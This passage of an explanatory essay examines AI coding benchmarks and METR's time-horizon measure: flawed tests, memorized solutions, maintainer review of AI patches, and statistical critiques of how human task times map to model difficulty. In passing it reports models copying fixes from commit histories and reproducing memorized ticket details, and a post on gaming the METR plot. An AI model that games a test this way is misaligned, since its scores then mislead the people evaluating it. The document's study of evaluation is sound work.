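Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. The 82 tickets that OpenAI found faulty already make up 16.4% of it, not counting any faulty ones among the 362 that nobody audited. An evaluator who picked the tickets that o3 found hard, to test programming skill rigorously, would have got a set in which most tickets were faulty.

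If those 82 tickets were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, but 17 of Vals AI's entries do. Models must be passing many of the flawed tickets, either by guessing the unstated detail or by having memorized it. OpenAI found evidence of memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tickets that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned that Django 4.1 had introduced the parameter the tests required. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce some original fixes or exact details of tickets. Memorization might also help explain why the time bands stopped mattering for the best models, since a fix that took someone three hours need not be harder to recall than a quick one.

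OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of flawed tests and leaked solutions, and urged other developers to stop too. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months. By September 1 it was 97%, and Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tickets, as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories,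 The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### What maintainers would merge

Tests can also be too lenient, passing changes that are unfit for the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tickets. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which patches were AI-written.

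The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. METR treats this as noise in the review process and divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The models' automated test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, and 35 points higher than their unadjusted rates.

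Maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the issue. The opposite error, in which tests reject a valid fix, was rare. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tickets and found it in one. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI chose tickets that a strong model kept failing, and METR's check covered only a few tickets from three projects.

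The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence, and in scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster. The agents had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. An agent that passes the tests for a ticket labeled "30 minutes" has not necessarily done the half hour of work that a maintainer would accept.

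### Price as a label

Freelance jobs don't need annotators to label them, because the client and freelancer have already agreed on a fee. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) used 1,488 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, worth $1 million in total. According to Ben's Bites' *SWE-Lancer*, the jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature and included technical decisions as well as coding. The fees let OpenAI report results as money earned. In early 2025, the leading models failed most of the jobs.

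Scoring by money earned weights each job by its price. The $32,000 job counts as much as 640 of the $50 jobs and makes up about 3% of the total. A model could therefore complete most of the jobs but earn less than half the money, or the reverse.

A fee is only a rough guide to difficulty because it depends on how urgently the client wants the work and what freelancers will accept, as well as on effort. It also may not reflect the kind of effort that gives models trouble. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI SWE-Lancer Research*, reports that the models were better at fixing bugs than at understanding what caused them, much like the agents that edited matplotlib's display code. A cheap bug with an obscure cause could therefore be harder for a model than an expensive feature with a clear specification.

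*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), a later benchmark, uses more than 1,100 freelance-style programming tasks labelled with estimated rather than market prices, averaging $306. These labels don't record what anyone paid, so they have the weaknesses of an annotator's time estimate as well as those of price.

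## METR's time-horizon measure and its task suite

METR's time horizon has become the best-known measure of AI capability based on how difficult tasks are for humans. METR gauges that difficulty mostly by timing people as they work, rather than by using freelance fees or annotators' estimates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and charted models' horizons against their release dates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. It therefore matters how much the horizons depend on which tasks METR chose and which people it timed.

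### From timed attempts to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite that METR introduced in early 2026, has 228 tasks from three sources:

- SWAA: 66 single-step tasks that take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names
- HCAST: 157 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take from about a minute to 30 hours, such as writing a script to convert data after working out the rules from examples (56 minutes)
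- RE-Bench: five open-ended machine-learning projects of eight hours each, such as turning the small language model GPT-2 into an effective chatbot

The tasks belong to 79 families, one of which consists of crossword puzzles of different sizes. Every task comes with a program that scores the answer and written instructions that are the same for people and agents.

About four baseliners typically attempt each task. METR records their screens to catch cheating and pays bonuses for success and speed. It sets the task's human time to the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, where an ordinary average would give 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times on a task tend to differ by ratios, and because it predicted models' success better.

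METR handled some tasks differently. On RE-Bench, everyone had eight hours, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for about that long. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a special web app, because the usual setup adds several seconds of overhead. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

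METR then runs each model on each task about six to eight times, marks every run as a success or a failure, and fits a curve for that model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds into a probability. The fit estimates the model's 50% horizon h and a slope β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is close to the Rasch model, but uses log t in place of a difficulty estimated from models' results. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

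When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log h − log t) has to equal log 4, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes, because (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099 and 0.099 × 720 minutes is about 71 minutes. These values are close to the ones for Claude Opus 4.6 in a METR research note by Barry (March 2026). The shallow curve predicts success on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 66% at four-hour tasks and 40% at 24-hour tasks. With the same h and a steeper slope of β = 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

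To calculate error bars, METR randomly resamples the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the runs of each task, and refits the curve. It repeats this process thousands of times.

### Why METR uses human time

Kwa and colleagues wanted a unit that means something outside the benchmark. Readers learn little from a score of 60% unless they know the questions, but most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in two hours.

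METR also needed one scale for very weak and very strong models. Most benchmarks are too hard for old models and soon become too easy for new ones, so they can't be used to compare GPT-2 with a model released six years later. On METR's original suite, GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds and o3's was 110 minutes. A model's horizon depends only on its own results and the times humans took on the tasks. In item response theory, by contrast, adding a new model can change the estimated difficulty of the tasks, and therefore the estimated ability of every other model.

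All of this depends on human time predicting model success. On the original suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in average success rate, partly because the tasks range so widely in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if the link was too weak, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half the models. The multiplier in the worked example above is 1.52.

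METR has always put more weight on the trend than on any single horizon. If the suite's two-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for models, all the models' horizons will be too long, but the growth rate may still be about right. In Kwa's 2026 note on the method's limits, the two numbers that mattered most were the doubling time (six to seven months) and the date when the trend reaches a month of work (2030).

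### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Combining short tasks also does not make a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work.

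A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a newcomer two hours, such as the contractors who worked on issues from METR's own repository. Three models' results on those issues were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day, even in software.

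A manager also can't use a horizon to decide which tasks to hand over to AI. Kwa points out that some work, where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons at success rates that high. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of human completion time, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can automate, either. An agent that needs help half as often may have more complicated problems when it does need help.

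The 50% and 80% horizons are less independent than they look, since the same two-parameter curve determines both. Barry showed this by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

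Critics have also disputed what the 80% horizon measures. It could be the length at which a model's success rate falls below 80% on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second horizon is shorter because the hardest tasks of a given length lower the average success rate. In an exchange under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the critic's analysis gave about 110 minutes for the first version and 5 minutes for the second, apparently for Claude Opus 4.5, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. The reply on METR's behalf was that its method is closer to the second version, since the curve uses every run on every task. Under either version, the 80% horizon does not mean reliable success on tasks of that length, because the model will fail nearly every time on some much shorter tasks.

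### How the choice of tasks changes the results

METR's switch from its original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, to version 1.1 is a natural experiment in task choice. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. METR then re-estimated horizons for 14 models.

| Model | Horizon on 170 tasks | Horizon on 228 tasks | Change |
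|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Between METR's first task suite and its second, the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on the first suite (four doublings) and 59 times on the second (nearly six). The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days, but METR had not rerun the earliest models and used their old estimates in both versions.

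METR also changed the software it uses to run its tests. On the old tasks, this change alone lowered GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, the horizons were nearly the same. METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

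METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural consequence of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. Nearly all the new time horizons are within the old error bars, but extrapolating the recent trend would give a noticeably different forecast depending on which of two reasonable suites METR had used. Neither suite is a sample from a predefined task distribution.

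Removing tasks can change the measured horizon just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and Barry recalculated the horizons without those tasks. The 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10% for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on four of them in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded on the same four in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized solutions, which would explain such a jump. The tasks involve making a program run faster or a model score higher, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at that kind of optimization in general. If so, its improvement was real, but a few optimization tasks added nearly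 five hours to a figure that people read as a measure of all software work.

### The test of "messy" tasks

METR's tasks are less messy than most paid work. A program can score them, they involve no other people or agents, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. To test whether this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messier, such as limited resources, a novel situation or the need to coordinate in real time. Three people labeled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for these features, and each task got one point per feature.

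Agents did worse on messier tasks than human completion time predicted. Each extra point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and the score explained about a quarter of the variation in success rates that human time did not.

Progress was no slower on the messier tasks, however. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

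This is reassuring only about mildly messy tasks. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. Without tasks in that range, the suite can't be used to measure how well models do there or how fast they are improving. However, the researchers picked features that they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the score probably makes messiness look more harmful than it would be for later models.

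### Errors in the human times

To measure how noisy the human times are, Barry compared different people's times on the same task, and compared experts' estimates with times that METR measured later. About 80% of successful attempts are within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. Barry's figures imply that if four successful attempts were averaged for each task, 80% of human times would be within a factor of about 1.65.

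Noise like this doesn't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, Barry added extra noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this cut the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though Barry considers any reduction from zero to 60% possible. The 80% horizon rose by 9%. Horizons for models before Opus 4.5 changed little.

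Failed attempts are a separate problem. In the original study, 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR discarded the times from the rest. Kwa and colleagues explain that they had too few attempts to work out how success on each task depends on time spent. They also thought that many failures were poor evidence of the task's difficulty, because some baseliners lacked the right expertise and the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to better-paying work. But a task that half the people fail is probably harder than the successful times suggest, and on the longest tasks the human success rate was often below 50%.

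The same choice affects comparisons between models and people. When Kwa and colleagues fitted METR's curve to the baseliners' results, the human time horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours a task. They consider that figure artificially low because so many baseliners quit early.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, estimated how these uncertainties affect the final results. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people's times typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

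For Opus 4.6, counting failures would offset much of the reduction from Barry's noise correction. The level of any one horizon is therefore quite uncertain, and it is unclear even whether the net error makes it too high or too low.

The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. An error that multiplies every human time by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number too, so the growth rate doesn't change. Only an error that varies with task length can change the growth rate. Kwa argues that even this would matter little, since the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. For example, if the longest tasks really take three times as long as METR estimates, the shortest times are right, and the error grows steadily in between, then a range of 13.3 doublings becomes 14.9. The true doubling time is then about a tenth shorter than the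 measured one.

That argument is weaker for the recent trend. The time horizon doubled only 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour, and Opus 4.6, at twelve, and a threefold error that built up over that stretch would raise the count to 5.2. Most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. ErnestScribbler raises the related worry that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the times for long tasks are too short compared with the others. The public data aren't enough to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for more.

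### Witkin's case against the graph

The harshest published criticism is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), which argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. METR had not commented when the article appeared, but Kwa's note from the same month addresses many of the same points.

Witkin would make the messier tasks the headline result because METR itself says they are closer to real work. No model in METR's chart exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half, which fairly describes how far models were from doing such work reliably. But the messier tasks also tend to be longer, so length explains part of the gap between the two halves.

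A second objection is that models may have seen the answers. Witkin counts about a third of the HCAST tasks as having public solutions, and another large group as public without public solutions. When Barry recalculated the time horizons without public tasks, most barely changed, which is partly reassuring. However, Barry classed only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks as public, a much smaller share than Witkin did, so the recalculation may still have included some of the tasks that worry Witkin.

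Witkin mainly criticizes the human times. METR recruited baseliners largely through its employees' professional networks, got about three successful attempts per task, and paid people by the hour. Witkin argues that the sample is biased and tiny, and that hourly pay gave people an incentive to work slowly.

The sample is small, and METR agrees that its times are probably too long for experts who know the project. It is less clear that the pay slowed people down. By Witkin's account, the fastest person to complete a task successfully received a bonus equal to the full hourly rate times everyone's average time. For someone earning $75 an hour on a task that averages four hours, the bonus would be $300. If three equally skilled people compete, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth $100, while needlessly taking an extra hour earns $75. METR's researchers noticed the opposite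 problem, with people rushing or giving up.

Defenders of the graph reply that inflated times would change only the scale, not the growth rate. Witkin disputes this, arguing that real experts would speed up most on the long tasks. Those tasks would then be much shorter than measured, and progress would be slower than it looks.

The evidence Witkin cites for inflated times mostly suggests the opposite of Witkin's conclusion. In METR's recordings of 50 attempts, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This fixed overhead inflates short times proportionally more than long ones, as it did for the contractors on METR's own repository. If that holds across the suite, METR has overstated early models' abilities, and the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. However, the repository test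 covered only four issues, and nobody has timed project experts on METR's longest tasks.

Witkin is also right that METR's error bars treat the human times as exact. Witkin expected the missing uncertainty to be enormous, but ErnestScribbler's 14% figure suggests that random error is modest. That figure doesn't account for any bias shared by everyone METR recruited, because resampling their times can't reveal it.

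Witkin replied in Transformer to the argument that other benchmarks show similar trends, saying that they share many of the same faults. Annotators guessed many of their human times, and AI companies train hard for them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but this doesn't make METR's results worthless. The weaknesses in METR's results mostly affect the level of the horizons and the recent trend. The finding that horizons grew from seconds to hours in six years would hold even if the errors were several times larger than anyone has proposed.

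### Few tasks in the range that decides the result

A model's 50% horizon depends most on tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For the best models of 2025, these were tasks of roughly one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that the suite had only 14 tasks in that range, so each makes up 7% of them. A company that improved its model on the few topics these tasks cover, deliberately or not, could therefore lengthen the model's horizon without a comparable gain on other work.

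One commenter replied that the exponential trend appears with many different curves, so it doesn't depend on METR's choice of a logistic one. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because every curve uses the same 14 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship between human time and model difficulty isn't linear, which is another reason to want more tasks at each length. METR's error bars do reflect the shortage. On the original suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa concedes that the number of tasks, though originally fine, had become a problem because METR lacked tasks of more than two hours.

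Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Models then outgrew the new tasks too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and doesn't take the estimate literally.

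The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so for a model this strong the upper part of the curve is largely a guess based on its shape. Since May 2026, METR's page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

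Adding long tasks takes a lot of work because somebody has to spend days on each one to establish its human time. METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 now strongly affect the horizons of the strongest models, but their times are estimates of a kind that Barry found could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

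## How human time converts to model difficulty in the METR data

METR's formula assumes that model difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles, whether from 5 minutes to 10 or from 5 hours to 10. If that is wrong, an AI model's time horizon could grow a lot with little change in what the model can do. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked the assumption on METR's public data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI models up to Claude Mythos. They let the data determine how human time converts to model difficulty, instead of assuming a fixed increase per doubling.

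### A formula that leaves the conversion open

Their second statistical model, which they call Model 2, is a form of IRT. It gives each task a difficulty θ with three parts:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here t is the task's human time, and f is a smooth curve that need not be straight but never decreases, so longer tasks are never easier on average. The family effect shifts the difficulty of all tasks in a family together. For example, METR's crosswords might all be harder for AI than their length suggests. The task effect covers whatever is specific to one task. Both effects average to zero, but their typical size can vary with task length.

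The chance of success then depends on ability and difficulty, as in the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = α − βθ

Each AI model has its own ability α, but all of them share the slope β, which sets how quickly success falls as difficulty rises. METR's formula is a simpler version in which f is a straight line and both effects are zero, but each AI model has its own slope.

An AI model has even odds of success when θ equals α/β, so its 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve f reaches α/β. The family and task effects don't change this horizon, because at 50% the unusually hard tasks of a given length cancel out the unusually easy ones. At 80% they don't cancel, so a wider spread of difficulties shortens the horizon.

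Converting difficulty back to human time is risky where f is nearly flat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f rises by 1 for each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by 0.5 in total. Going from 3 minutes to 30 then adds about 0.43 to difficulty, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours adds 3.3. An AI model with a 3-minute horizon would need to improve by 0.43 to reach a 30-minute horizon. The same improvement would raise a 30-minute horizon to about 40 minutes.

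### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The real data look much like this. Nguyen and Fithian found that f is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. So on average, a 25-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI models than a 3-minute one.

The flat stretch matters most for six AI models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their success rates barely fall across the stretch, but METR's curve has to keep falling there. The flexible version puts some of their horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the straight-line and flexible versions nearly match, so the flat stretch is not a reason to doubt the latest horizons.

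Earlier studies had considered a straight line adequate. Liu and colleagues fitted one to METR's older set of 170 tasks and obtained their R² of 0.81. Jonas Moss also fitted a straight line, in the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and saw little curvature. These results are compatible with a flat stretch, because it covers only about four of the suite's more than 16 doublings of human time, and a line that fits the rest well will have a high R² overall.

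The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. Noise in the human times could contribute, because very noisy times are a poor measure of difficulty. But f keeps rising for the longest tasks, whose times are probably even noisier because most are estimates. The time people spend reading instructions is not a good explanation either, because it squeezes short tasks into a narrower range of recorded times, which should make f steeper.

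### Repeated runs mostly agree

METR runs each AI model on each task several times. If the outcome depended only on the task's length and luck, a model attempting a task right at its 50% horizon would get the same result in eight out of eight runs less than 1% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸). Results on very easy and very hard tasks would match much more often. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that, over the whole suite, about 60% of sets of runs should be all successes or all failures, but 83% actually are.

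A 50% success rate at a given task length therefore comes largely from a mix of tasks the model reliably solves and tasks it reliably fails. If an agent fails a task at its 50% horizon, a second attempt at the same task will probably have less than even odds of success.

Because of this agreement, extra runs add less information than independent runs would. For example, if eight runs had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average would be about as precise as that of two independent runs (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 1.8). Model 2 estimates this correlation from the data and gives repeated runs less weight accordingly.

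### Predictions for task families left out of the fit

A flexible curve will always fit the data it was fitted to at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it also better predicts results for tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four groups, predicted results for the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. Leaving out whole families matters because a statistical model fitted to results from three crosswords would have an unfair advantage in predicting results for a fourth.

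They scored the predictions in four ways. Two were standard measures of how close predicted probabilities come to actual results. The other two tested the 50% and 80% horizons directly by penalizing each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer one. The two errors carried equal penalties for the 50% horizon. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task was penalized four times as heavily as a success on a longer one, so the expected penalty is lowest when the horizon is placed where success falls to 80%. They calculated each score with three different weightings of tasks and families, which gave 12 measures.

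Nguyen and Fithian used a strong baseline, a version of METR's formula with a single slope for all AI models. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the research note that tested the effect of noisy human times, Barry also compared about ten alternative curves, and this version best predicted left-out families. It lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over eight. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it beats METR's published formula on 11 of their 12 measures.

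Model 2 did better than this baseline on all 12 measures. So did the simpler Model 1, which has the same kind of flexible curve but no family or task effects. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate curve for each AI model and so had far less data for each one than a curve shared by 26 models has.

The twelve-out-of-twelve result is weak evidence for its size because all the measures reuse the same predictions and results. For most models taken individually, the uncertainty interval for the improvement includes zero, and much of the total gain comes from the six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The evidence for a flat stretch is good when all the models are pooled, but the corrected horizon of any one model is much less certain. The test also used left-out families from METR's own suite, so it provides no evidence about other kinds of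 work.

### Five questions about a label

METR's approach is an example of what Nguyen and Fithian call capability anchoring, which means expressing an AI model's ability in the units of some outside label. The label could equally be a price or an expert's rating. They list five questions to ask of any such measure:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
2. Do one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well enough?
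3. Does the label have a clear meaning that is the same for every task, and did someone measure it well?
4. Does the label predict difficulty, and therefore success?
5. Do equal steps in the label mean equal steps in difficulty?

Most published criticism of time horizons concerns the first three questions. Nguyen and Fithian assume favorable answers to those so that they can study the last two, predictiveness and comparability.

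Human time fails to predict model success when two AI models have very different horizons but nearly the same chance of success on any given task. For example, one model might succeed on 50% of 4-minute tasks and 48% of 15-minute tasks, and another on 52% and 50%. Their horizons are 4 and 15 minutes, so the second looks almost four times as capable, but it succeeds only two percentage points more often. METR's suite is close to this pattern for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Over the suite's full range, human time predicts success well, though it doesn't for some other kinds of task, such as questions about videos.

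Moss estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than usual is as difficult for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For example, a 10-minute task would be as difficult as a typical 47-minute one. If the spread follows a bell curve, about one task in six is even harder for its length. Barry replied that some of this spread is error in the human times, especially the estimated ones. That is probably right, but both the errors and the real variation affect anyone who uses human time to judge model difficulty.

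Comparability fails on METR's chart because the steps from 3 minutes to 30 and from 30 minutes to 5 hours look equal but differ greatly in model difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian suggest checking comparability by plotting the predicted success rate on tasks of fixed lengths, such as 1 minute, 4 minutes, 15 minutes and 1 hour, against model release dates. If the label is comparable, the lines are evenly spaced. For METR's data, the 4-minute and 15-minute lines nearly overlap.

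This check will be needed again if METR adds longer tasks, because f may not continue in a straight line beyond the current limit of 30 hours. If it flattens, horizons could rise from days to months with little improvement in ability, and if it steepens, they could stall while models keep improving.

### METR's horizons are almost exactly a measure of ability

One result favors METR. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI model's ability α from Model 2 without converting it to human time. Ability has no natural unit, so they shifted and stretched its scale to match the logarithm of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The match was nearly perfect (R² = 0.996) and visibly closer than the match between METR's horizons and Model 2's horizons.

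The flat stretch covers only a small part of the suite, and the estimate of an AI model's ability depends on its results on every task. METR's straight line was therefore close enough to estimate ability well, even though it gave some wrong horizons.

This supports METR's ranking of AI models and the rough shape of its trend. A steady rise on METR's logarithmic chart corresponds to a steady rise in ability, and the flat stretch did not create the trend. METR's chart is a better guide to progress than a chart of correct horizons would be, because correct horizons would rise very quickly from 2 to 30 minutes.

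The estimates in minutes do not get the same support, because Nguyen and Fithian chose the shift and the stretch to make the two scales agree. That agreement therefore can't show that "4 minutes" is the right number for GPT-4. They argue that if f is not a straight line, METR's estimates shouldn't be called time horizons, though they remain valuable as measures of ability. Both sets of numbers also come from the same tasks, so if those tasks are unrepresentative, both will be wrong in the same way.

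### Does any measure of capability have equal intervals?

Even if ability is the better quantity to plot, equal steps in ability may not be equal amounts of progress. Lewis's essay *General capability* (August 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of progress. The Celsius scale has equal steps, since each extra degree is the same amount of warming, but exam scores generally don't. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics exam is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better.

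IRT does not remove the problem. In the Rasch model, going from a 27% to a 50% chance of success is one unit, and going from 50% to 88% is two. Those distances depend on the statistician's choice of a logistic curve, and other curves often fit about as well. Lewis considers this choice fairly minor and is more doubtful that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. If the shapes can differ, the data determine only the order of the AI models.

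The Rasch model has equal intervals in one sense, since an extra unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models*, evaluators can test this property on AI systems because response probabilities are observable. Lewis replies that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure AI models' performance on the test questions, and that this performance could have almost any increasing relationship to the capability people care about.

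Time horizons produce odd results if one reads them as amounts of capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719. The 426-minute gain is larger than 293, so that one update would count as more progress than all of AI history up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this example may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its estimate is very uncertain. But any steady exponential has the same consequence. With a doubling time of six months, the gain of the past seven months always exceeds all earlier gains combined.

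Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in the time horizon may have more to do with people than with AI, because the time people need for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A child who hasn't learned the multiplication tables may take many times longer over a sum than an adult, and that adult would need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an hour. If so, the logarithm of the horizon is closer than the horizon itself to what people mean by capability. The logarithm is also nearly proportional to the percentage of METR's tasks that an AI model solves, with each doubling of the horizon adding about six percentage points. On that scale, progress looks like a straight line with a bend around 2024.

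Most claims that progress has accelerated are based on the bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in three of four measures: the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using IRT. Two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had little data from before reasoning models.

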